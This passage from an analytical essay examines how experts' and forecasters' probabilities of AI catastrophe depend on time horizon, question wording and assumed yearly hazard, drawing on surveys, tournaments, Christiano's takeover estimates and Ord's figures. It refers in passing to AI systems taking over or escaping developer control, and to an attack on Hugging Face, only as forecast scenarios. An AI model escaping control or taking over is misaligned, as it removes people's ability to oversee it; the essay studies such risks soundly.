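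Researchers who saw no time horizon did not typically answer close to 100%, as they would have if they had believed in a constant yearly hazard and worked out what it implied. Either they expect the hazard to fall, or they didn't do that calculation.

An early transition would explain the result. Respondents to the same survey gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which would leave decades for any resulting catastrophe to happen within a century. A commenter on the forum post *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than 100 years away.

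But other answers in the survey fit this explanation badly. Grace and colleagues found that the date by which respondents gave automation even odds was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations. If catastrophe could come only after all occupations were automatable, nearly half of the risk should lie beyond the 100-year limit, and the mean answer to the question with that limit should have been eight or nine per cent instead of 14.4%. The gap could be smaller if the most worried researchers also expected automation soonest. Respondents seem to have been thinking of the earlier date, or of no date.

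Rounding could also hide a real effect. People tend to answer such questions with 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and a researcher who believed in a 6% risk overall and a 5% risk this century might well write 5% for both. The published results contain a sign of this clustering. Grace, in *FAQ*, considered what would happen if the least worried people had dropped out of the survey or skipped the question. In the worst case, the true median would be the answer at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. The answers between the 45th percentile and the median are therefore all 5%, so a modest shift in opinion could leave the median unchanged.

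The third possibility is that respondents paid little attention to the horizon and reported a general level of worry about AI. Answers to the loss-of-control version give this some support. Extinction because people can't control AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should be smaller. But its mean estimate was 3.2 points higher, a difference not easily explained by chance, and its median was twice as high. Describing how the disaster would happen apparently made it seem more likely. If naming a cause can push an estimate in the wrong direction, an unchanged median is weak evidence that respondents thought carefully about the years after 2123.

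Comparing estimates for 10 years and 100 years would separate these explanations better. Respondents who expected a transition around 2047 should give a much lower figure for 10 years than for 100, while those reporting a general worry would hardly change their answer.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

The same researchers also answered a question similar to one about transition risk. They had to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

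If the catastrophe depends on such machines, assuming that they will arrive should raise the estimated risk, or leave it unchanged for anyone already certain that they will. Yet the mean was well below the 16.2% from the question with no horizon and no such assumption. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably lowered the estimates by reminding people of the good and middling possibilities. The format of the question may therefore have changed the mean several times as much as the 100-year limit did.

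The format of a question can have a much larger effect. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

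Grace doubts that the researchers' 5% stands for some tiny number. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant tiny risks. If unfamiliarity with small probabilities had inflated the answers, further thought should have lowered them, but researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of superhuman machines gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the rest. These are good reasons to believe that the median researcher sees a real risk. They don't establish that an answer of 5% reflects a different belief from an answer of 4% or 7%, which is the precision needed to detect a modest effect of the time horizon.

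Grace draws a more limited conclusion from the random groups. If the typical answer is 5% within 100 years, the typical researcher must put the risk for all time at 5% or more. This holds whichever explanation is right, but it only sets a minimum. Someone who said 5% for the next 100 years could consistently say 50% for all time.

The headline median has hardly moved. The 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for extinction with no horizon stayed at 5%, while the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. That is reasonable if researchers regard the danger as a transition risk that doesn't depend on the date. If they thought extra years of preparation made the transition safer, the earlier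 date should have raised their estimates. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on a further round in 2024, sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Estimates can depend far more on who answers than on the time horizon. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience of a Harvard event an adapted version of the question with no horizon. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are likely to be more worried than the average researcher. The wording had also changed slightly, respondents chose a band instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the AI Impacts survey.

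### Asking for a date instead of a probability

People give inconsistent forecasts of AI progress depending on whether a survey fixes the horizon and asks for a probability or fixes the probability and asks for a date. The answers should agree, because both questions are about the same belief.

Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely each milestone was within set horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for each milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. For machines that outperform people at every task, estimates reached a 50% chance after 34 years in the first group and 17 years in the second. Earlier rounds of the survey found a difference in the same direction. Nobody knows which form of question gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts weights the two equally.

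To compare the groups, an analyst has to fit a continuous curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves often used for waiting times, and averaged the results. A different curve would change the dates somewhat, but applying the same method to both groups still produced a twofold gap.

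This matters for any estimate of catastrophe that includes a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose advanced AI arrives at a constant rate and its arrival carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A 50% chance that it arrives within 17 years corresponds to an arrival rate of about 4.1% a year, and a 50% chance within 34 years corresponds to about 2.0%.

| Horizon | Risk if even odds come after 17 years | Risk if even odds come after 34 years |
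|---|---|---|
| 17 years | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 34 years | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| 100 years | 9.8% | 8.7% |

The wording of the timing question nearly doubles the short-term risk but makes little difference over a century, because the transition has probably happened by then under either curve. Asking about catastrophe over 100 years therefore avoids much of this disagreement, but gives little information about the next two decades.

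Respondents were asked only for probabilities of extinction. If the effect carries over, a question such as "By what year will the chance of an existential catastrophe reach 5%?" might produce earlier dates than those probabilities suggest. Many people might also answer "never", which would show that they think the total risk will stay below 5% forever.

### Forecasters who answer for several dates

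The respondents in the AI Impacts experiment never saw one another's version of the question, so nothing drew their attention to the horizon. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, each participant gave estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100 and could compare the three.

The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on shorter-term questions, and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, biology and existential risk. They made estimates alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised them. Karger and colleagues report median forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period and for extinction from AI, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

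| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The time from mid-2022 to the end of 2100 is about nine times as long as the time to the end of 2030. If the yearly hazard were constant, the small probabilities given for 2030 should grow roughly ninefold by 2100. But the experts' estimate of extinction grew 150-fold, and the superforecasters' grew 3,800-fold.

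Both groups must therefore have expected the hazard to rise from its 2022 level. The rates below would produce the median extinction forecasts if the hazard stayed constant within each period.

| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 to 2030 | 0.00001% a year | 0.002% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.0015% a year | 0.054% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.007% a year | 0.039% a year |

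The experts' implied hazard rises more than twentyfold after 2030, then falls by a little over a quarter in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' hazard keeps rising through 2100, so their 0.38% estimate is a much weaker guide to risk in the following century than the experts' 3%.

Rates calculated from median forecasts may not match any single forecaster's view, because the median for each date may come from a different person. Suppose three people put the risk by 2050 at 1%, 2% and 9%, and the risk by 2100 at 10%, 2% and 9%, respectively. The median rises from 2% to 9%, although two of the three expect no additional risk after 2050.

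Even so, people who answer for several dates clearly can distinguish between them. The unchanged median in the AI Impacts survey may be partly due to its design, in which no respondent had to reconcile answers for two horizons. But asking people about several dates suggests that the date should matter, and they may spread out their answers to look consistent.

### What two opposed groups expect after 2100

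The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree try to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks in spring 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the risk, read background material and looked for shorter-term questions whose answers might change their minds.

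The two groups' estimates hardly converged. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. For the next 1,000 years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. That question covered more outcomes than the one about 2100, including severe falls in population or human wellbeing that would not count as existential catastrophes.

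| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Constant yearly hazard that would give this | 0.0016% | 0.29% |
| Chance over 1,000 years at that hazard | 1.5% | 94% |
| Chance they gave for a wider set of outcomes over 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The worried group's 40% is far below the 94% that a constant hazard would give. The 40% also covers more outcomes than existential catastrophe, which can only have raised it, so the gap is good evidence that the group expects the hazard to decline. They regard AI mainly as a transition risk, with most of the danger before 2100.

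The sceptics' gap is in the opposite direction, and the broader definition could explain some or all of it. If their hazard were constant, the additional outcomes would have to be about 22 times as likely as the existential ones to bring the total to 30%. That is conceivable, because a lasting fall in wellbeing is much easier to imagine than extinction. The other explanation is that they expected powerful AI to arrive later and to bring most of its danger after 2100. A question about the same narrow outcome over 1,000 years would have shown which explanation was right.

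The two groups' estimates for this century differ by a factor of more than 160, but their answers imply similar risks for the following nine centuries, if we take the figures at face value and treat the outcomes as the same. Given no disaster before 2100, the sceptics' answers imply a 30% chance of one between 2100 and about 3023, and the worried group's answers imply 25%.

So a single figure for 2100 exaggerates how differently the two groups see AI in the long run, but not how much they disagree about what to do now. Someone who expects the danger after 2100 has decades to build institutions and improve safety research, while someone who expects a 20% risk before then may have only a few years.

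### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Such a catastrophe isn't necessarily existential.

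Experts answered under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table also gives the constant hazard that would produce each increase in the median.

| Up to the end of | Slow progress: chance | Slow progress: hazard in the period | Rapid progress: chance | Rapid progress: hazard in the period |
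|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.018% a year | 1% | 0.22% a year |
| 2050 | 1% | 0.046% a year | 5% | 0.21% a year |
| 2100 | 2% | 0.020% a year | 10% | 0.11% a year |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. The figures for 2100 alone would not show that rapid progress brings the danger forward as well as increasing it.

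Under rapid progress, the implied hazard stays level until 2050 and then halves. A single early transition that ended the danger would instead produce a spike followed by a rate near zero. In the second half of the century, the hazard in the rapid scenario is still about five times that in the slow one, at least 20 years after the burst of progress that separates them. Judging by these medians, the typical expert expects AI to become somewhat safer over time but remain dangerous.

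In their written reasons, forecasters agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would frighten governments into requiring protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. That belief would justify a hazard that falls over time, but only if the smaller disasters came first and institutions still worked afterwards.

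Experts treated lesser harms more like a steady hazard. They put a 62% chance on AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happened, they gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. A constant hazard of about 4% a year would reach 62% by the end of 2050, with half of that probability falling before late 2035 and a quarter before the autumn of 2030. The experts' dates are therefore consistent with their 62% estimate and a steady hazard, if the conditional question concerned events up to 2050.

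The superforecasters gave a 70% chance of such an event by 2050 and the same dates, which fit a constant hazard of about 5% a year. Both groups thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Experience with industrial accidents and hacking may make it easier to think about these events as a rate, but nobody has similar experience of an AI system killing a tenth of humanity.

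In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the median estimate of the risk before 2100 was 25%, five times the AI researchers' median for the next 100 years. The next table shows what the answers would imply if each group believed the hazard was constant.

| Group | Median | Constant yearly hazard | Chance over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 collaboration | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.0016% | 1.5% |
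| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (extinction only) | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament (extinction only) | 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 32% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | 5% within 100 years | 0.051% | 40% |
| Worried group in the 2023 collaboration | 20% by 2100 | 0.29% | 94% |
| Safety leaders in 2026 | 25% before 2100 | 0.38% | 98% |

The figures in the last column are a test of the constant-rate assumption, not forecasts. Only the two groups in the collaboration answered a question about 1,000 years, and both gave answers far from what a constant rate implies. Converting the safety leaders' 25% to "0.38% a year" and applying that rate to later centuries would imply that they think catastrophe is nearly certain, which they may not believe.

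### What people make of a yearly risk

Psychologists have studied how people respond to short-term and long-term risks mainly by using hazards with known rates. Researchers can give people a yearly figure and check whether they judge the long-run risk correctly. They can also state the same risk as a yearly or a long-run figure and see which one makes people take precautions.

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) studied car travel in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. A single car trip in the United States carried a risk of death of about 1 in 3.5 million and a risk of disabling injury of about 1 in 100,000. Both risks seem too small to justify fastening a seat belt. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the risk of death rises to about 1 in 100 and the risk of disabling injury to about 1 in 3.

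The researchers told some people the risk per trip and others the risk over a lifetime. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to use seat belts more, compared with 10% in the per-trip group. Support for compulsory protection was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the per-trip group. These effects are large, given that the lifetime figures add no information except the number of trips. But people were reporting intentions and opinions, and nobody checked whether they later wore their seat belts.

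Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found a similar effect for floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006). People who were told the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, judged the danger to be greater than people who were told the risk for one year. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. In another experiment, photographs of flooded houses raised the perceived risk. This suggests that a long period may raise perceived risk partly by making the flood easier to picture, and not only by producing a bigger number.

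The effect can extend to decisions with money at stake. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther (2020) ran six experiments in which people chose whether to buy protection against rare losses. More people bought it when shown the cumulative probability over a longer period. The effect persisted when people made the decision repeatedly and saw the outcome each time, even though this experience might have led them to ignore the stated odds. When the period was very long, people became less sensitive to the size of the probability.

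People find it hard to work out a long-run risk from a yearly one without help. In *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises* (1990), Harriet Shaklee and Baruch Fischhoff found that many people underestimated how fast the risk of pregnancy builds up over years of using a contraceptive, and that some didn't realise it builds up at all.

An average estimate can hide the fact that some people guess too low and others too high. In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, Cristóbal De La Maza and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge cumulative flood risk. The answers fell into two clusters, one that severely underestimated the risk and one that moderately overestimated it. People who underestimated the risk also took more chances when choosing insurance. Giving people the cumulative figure for the relevant period improved both their judgements and their choices.

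In *Understanding Cumulative Risk* (2010), Rachel McCloy, Ruth Byrne and Philip Johnson-Laird investigated why people struggle with cumulative risk, using problems such as the chance of food poisoning after several portions of tainted meat. People did better when the wording directed them to the relevant cases, which for the second portion are the people who did not get ill from the first. Similarly, a 1% risk of catastrophe in the second year applies only to the futures that survive the first. Stating the problem in percentages or in frequencies, such as 80 people out of 100, made no reliable difference.

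These findings apply only in part to AI. They make it likely that many people would find "0.29% a year" less alarming than "20% by 2100", even though the two are equivalent over 77 years if the hazard is constant. But the participants weren't judging AI risk, and the size of the effect could be quite different for it. A driver can respond to a lifetime figure by wearing a seat belt, whereas most people can do little by themselves about an AI catastrophe.

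The experiments on arithmetic are weaker evidence of how AI researchers and forecasters make their estimates. A wrong long-run answer about flood risk is a mistake because the yearly rate is stated, but AI forecasters have no agreed rate to start from, and an estimate that fails to grow with the horizon may reflect a belief that the danger will end. The tournament participants' estimates also grew much faster than a constant yearly rate would allow, while those of Shaklee and Fischhoff's respondents grew too slowly.

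Underestimating how yearly risk accumulates could still matter for people who do regard AI as a continuing danger. A steady 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, so someone who believes in that yearly risk but guesses a total of 20% or 30% has missed more than half of it. To find out whether an AI researcher has made this mistake, a survey would have to ask the researcher for the hazard in several future years as well as for the total.

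## How should an estimate of catastrophic AI risk be stated?

Ord, Thorstad and Owen recommend different units for stating existential risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives the probability of an existential catastrophe from each danger over the next 100 years, which is 1 in 10 for AI. Thorstad wants the risk stated for each period, together with the background risk. Owen prefers to state the risk per transition and discuss the date of the transition separately.

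Ord warns that his estimates are meant "to show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post about his book. He adds that each could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 10% for AI covers a range from about 3% to 30%. The post raises the concern that readers will anchor on the figures anyway, and suggests that even this range may be too narrow, because the whole way of thinking behind an estimate can be wrong.

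Ord's figure is a period risk in Thorstad's sense, with a century as the period. The two therefore agree on how to state this century's risk, but differ over whether a forecaster must also state the risk for later centuries. Thorstad's calculations depend heavily on those later risks, which Ord's table leaves out.

Anyone who reports that a safety measure has cut the risk by "20%" should give the figures before and after, because the cut could be from 10% to 8% or from 30% to 10%.

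The conflict with Owen is deeper, because a figure per century combines an opinion about how dangerous AI is with an opinion about when it will arrive. Suppose one person is certain that superintelligence will arrive this century and thinks it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Another thinks it is only 20% likely to arrive but 50% likely to cause a catastrophe if it does. Both would say "10% this century", although they disagree about both the timing and the danger. Their estimates of the risk per transition would differ, at 10% and 50%, but that measure leaves out misuse and any danger that continues after the transition. A forecaster who can give several numbers doesn't have to choose between these recommendations.

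### Where the numbers come from

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of danger and rated ten methods of producing such claims. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

They accept the use of opinion but want researchers to collect it more carefully. One method they favour is the Delphi technique, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over two or more rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Experts with extreme answers have to justify them, and everyone can then revise their answers.

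Beard and colleagues also want forecasters to state their confidence separately from the probability. They cite as a model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports use words like "likely" for the probability of an outcome and a separate confidence scale for the quality of the evidence and the level of expert agreement. An estimate of asteroid risk could then carry high confidence and an estimate of AI risk low confidence, even if the probabilities were equal. Researchers often don't state their confidence because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look less credible.

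Combining several people's estimates can also give a misleading total. Three forecasters might give superintelligence a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and put the chance of extinction if it does at 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% risk of extinction, but the forecasters' own totals are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Researchers who want the total risk should ask each person for it, as well as for the two probabilities.

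Seth Baum, a risk researcher, published a reply that treats the probability of an existential catastrophe as the product of two factors, the chance that an initial event such as a nuclear war happens and the chance that it is severe enough to count as existential. For AI, a forecaster might estimate a 30% chance that a system escapes its developer's control for at least a week by 2040 and a 10% chance that such an escape proves irreversible, for a combined probability of 3%. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are mainly evidence about the first factor.

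Baum also argued that better estimates generally take more work, and that a decision doesn't always require a probability. A company that can cheaply repair a known security flaw doesn't need to calculate the total risk from AI first. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted the trade-off in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), but thought that researchers could easily make their methods simpler and better. They added that the right kind of claim depends on its context. A rough guess may be enough to start a discussion but a poor basis for a law.

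### Christiano's separate outcomes

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led a team at OpenAI, published a set of estimates because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. He had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%, and had also spoken of perhaps "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reduced this to a "50% chance" in its headline.

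In his written estimates, Christiano separates three outcomes that people often call "doom": AI systems taking control, most people dying, and humanity irreversibly ruining its future. The table shows how they overlap.

| What happens | Probability | Part in which most people die |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | 9% |
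| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | 0% |
| Total | 46% | 20% |

The 22% consists of a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over, and a 7% chance that only smarter systems, later built by those AIs, take over. In half of the takeovers, most people survive. Christiano would not describe the war deaths as "from AI", though they would result from the rapid change that AI brings.

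These estimates have an unusual horizon, the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, whenever that is. Christiano gave no horizon for takeover itself, but told a reader that almost all of the probability fell within those ten years. The figures are therefore close to a transition risk, with the transition limited to ten years. A reader asked for the chance in a particular calendar year, which can't be worked out from these estimates without a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. If it had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the risk didn't depend on the date, the 46% estimate would imply at least a 23% chance of a ruined future by 2050.

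The estimates also account for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. Without such efforts, Christiano would raise the chance of takeover by AI systems that people build from 15% to about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. Beard and colleagues use a different baseline, in which people keep reducing risk about as much as they do now. If a government deciding whether to act took 15% as the risk of doing nothing, it would understate Christiano's estimate of that risk by a factor of more than three.

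### What the public figures specify

Lists of experts' estimates usually give one number per person. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list twelve people, from the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. They list Christiano at 46%, which is his estimate for any kind of ruined future, but his estimate is 22% for takeover alone and 20% for the death of most people. Grey and Segerie do warn that "doom" has several meanings and that many experts give no timeframe.

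Two of the best-known estimates come from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, and Bengio spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote both to argue for an international halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

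Two other estimates include a date. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 if no other catastrophe came before the dangerous AI.

| Estimate | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
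|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | The date, and whether civilisation could recover |
| Bengio, 20% | A catastrophic result | The date, and what counts as catastrophic |
| Hubinger, above 10% | Extinction within ten years | How far above 10%, and when in the decade |
| Samotsvety, 25% | Takeover by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | Whether people survive it, and when in the century |
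| Christiano, 46% | A ruined future within ten years of powerful AI | When powerful AI arrives |
| Ord, 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | When in the century |

It is unclear from the quotations whether Amodei's and Bengio's similar figures describe the same danger. If Amodei's 10–25% covers the next ten years, it corresponds to a constant hazard of roughly 1% to 3% a year. If it covers a century, the yearly hazard is a tenth of that. People might also eventually recover from a civilisation-scale disaster, in which case part of the 10–25% isn't existential risk.

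Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since regulators act against far smaller risks in other industries. That conclusion doesn't depend much on the period the 10% covers, but the period does affect how soon governments would need to agree on a halt.

Hubinger estimated a 10% risk within a decade but also judged current models to be low-risk, so the yearly hazard he has in mind almost certainly rises. A constant hazard would mean a risk of at least 1% in the first year, which few people would call low. If the first year's risk were 0.1%, the remaining nine years would have to average about 1.2% a year to bring the total to 10%. "10% within a decade" therefore understates how dangerous the later years would be.

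### One estimate in three forms

Ord's 10% is the easiest of these to convert because he explained how he reached it. He started from roughly a one in two chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within the century.

| Form | Statement | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability | 10% between 2020 and 2120 | None |
| Hazard rate | 0.105% a year from 2020 to 2120 | Every year is equally dangerous |
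| Transition risk | 20% if such AI arrives | It has a 50% chance of arriving by 2120, it is the only source of danger, and any catastrophe follows quickly |

The assumption of a constant hazard rate is plainly false for the early 2020s, when no AI system could have overpowered humanity. Ord's 10% could also come from a rate of zero until 2040 and 0.13% a year from then until 2120, or from a rate of about 1.05% a year in the 2040s and zero in all other years.

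The transition risk requires more assumptions, but it is easier to update when forecasts of AI progress change. Ord's more recent range for the arrival of transformative AI implies about a 90% chance that it arrives within 100 years. If the 20% transition risk still applies under the slightly different definition of the AI, the risk for the next 100 years rises from 10% to 18%. Someone who kept saying "10% this century" would have lowered the transition risk to about 11% without noticing. Ord might have good reasons to choose either transition risk, or neither, but the figure per century doesn't show that there is a choice to make.

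### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard all such figures. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that each fails for AI.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no similar past events. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because they don't help predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

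A reliable theory could take the place of past cases, as it partly does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can calculate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. A yearly rate for asteroids therefore has a real basis, but nobody has an equally good theory of technological progress and government.

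That leaves personal judgement, and judgements of AI risk differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%. Governments can't settle the matter by choosing the forecasters with the best record on other questions, such as elections, because that record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor show this by imagining one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

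They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under the same scoring rule, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

Their main concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts AI development burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast, and it owes them more of an explanation than a bare number. Even officials may not know how to interpret the number. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own 15% estimate techno-optimistic.

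Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to events that have never happened. They object only that the existing estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too poorly supported to justify public policy. Some replies to their essay nevertheless defend the use of such probabilities. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), for example, accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief.

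A better reply is that officials will act on some opinion about the risk whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that words like "negligible" are even harder to interpret. Numbers can also expose mistakes that would go unnoticed in a phrase like "very unlikely". For example, a sceptic might put the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but say they would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. If the sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, their overall estimate should be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated figure.

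Defenders also point to forecasts that moved in the right direction as evidence came in. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This is good evidence that people can forecast wars a few months ahead, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast a catastrophe that might be decades away and might leave nobody to score the forecasts.

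The uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions. They say restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and the reader replied that such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. The reader's point seems right. Their argument refutes the claim that a 10% estimate by itself justifies a ban, but it gives governments no reason to plan as if the risk were zero.

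Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. To judge how much a policy would change the risk, a government needs an estimate of the risk without that policy. For climate change, economists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a useful product, so it's unclear what "no safety work" would mean. Christiano had the same difficulty with his 50% estimate. A government can avoid imagining a world with no safety work by comparing two specific policies, such as a particular licensing law and the present rules.

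### Does a yearly rate add false precision?

Christiano said that readers should treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. Converting estimates this rough into yearly rates makes them look more exact than they are. Ord's "1 in 10", for example, becomes 0.105% a year, but the extra digits come only from the arithmetic. Because Ord allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, the yearly rate should be stated as a range of about 0.03% to 0.4%. Even this range assumes that the danger is the same every year.

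A yearly rate is also harder to check, because it turns a moderate probability into a very small one. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, the number of forecasts needed to detect a forecaster who never goes below a given probability grows with the inverse fourth power of that probability. It takes roughly 10,000 forecasts if the minimum is 10%, and about a trillion if it is 0.1%. Beard and colleagues report that even superforecasters become much less accurate more than a year ahead. That is a reason to prefer short horizons, but for existential risk, the probabilities over short horizons are also the hardest to test.

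A forecaster can be more honest by giving several rough yearly rates than by giving one cumulative figure. "About 0.1% a year until 2030, then about 1% a year until 2040" includes the forecaster's opinion about timing, which "10% by 2040" leaves out. Others can then dispute the timing or ask what the forecaster expects to change in 2030. False precision in yearly rates comes mainly from using a single rate for the whole period and from giving more digits than the forecaster believes.

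Forecasters can also report the probability of outcomes that don't fit their categories. A commenter on Christiano's estimates gave a 31% chance of doom, a 36% chance that things would be fine, and a 33% chance of something that fitted neither description well. Leaving out the last group and scaling up the other two would give a 46% chance of doom, which looks more definite but contains less information.

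### A complete statement

A complete estimate specifies the outcome, the dates, the conditions, how the danger is spread over time, and the other risks assumed. With invented numbers, it might read:

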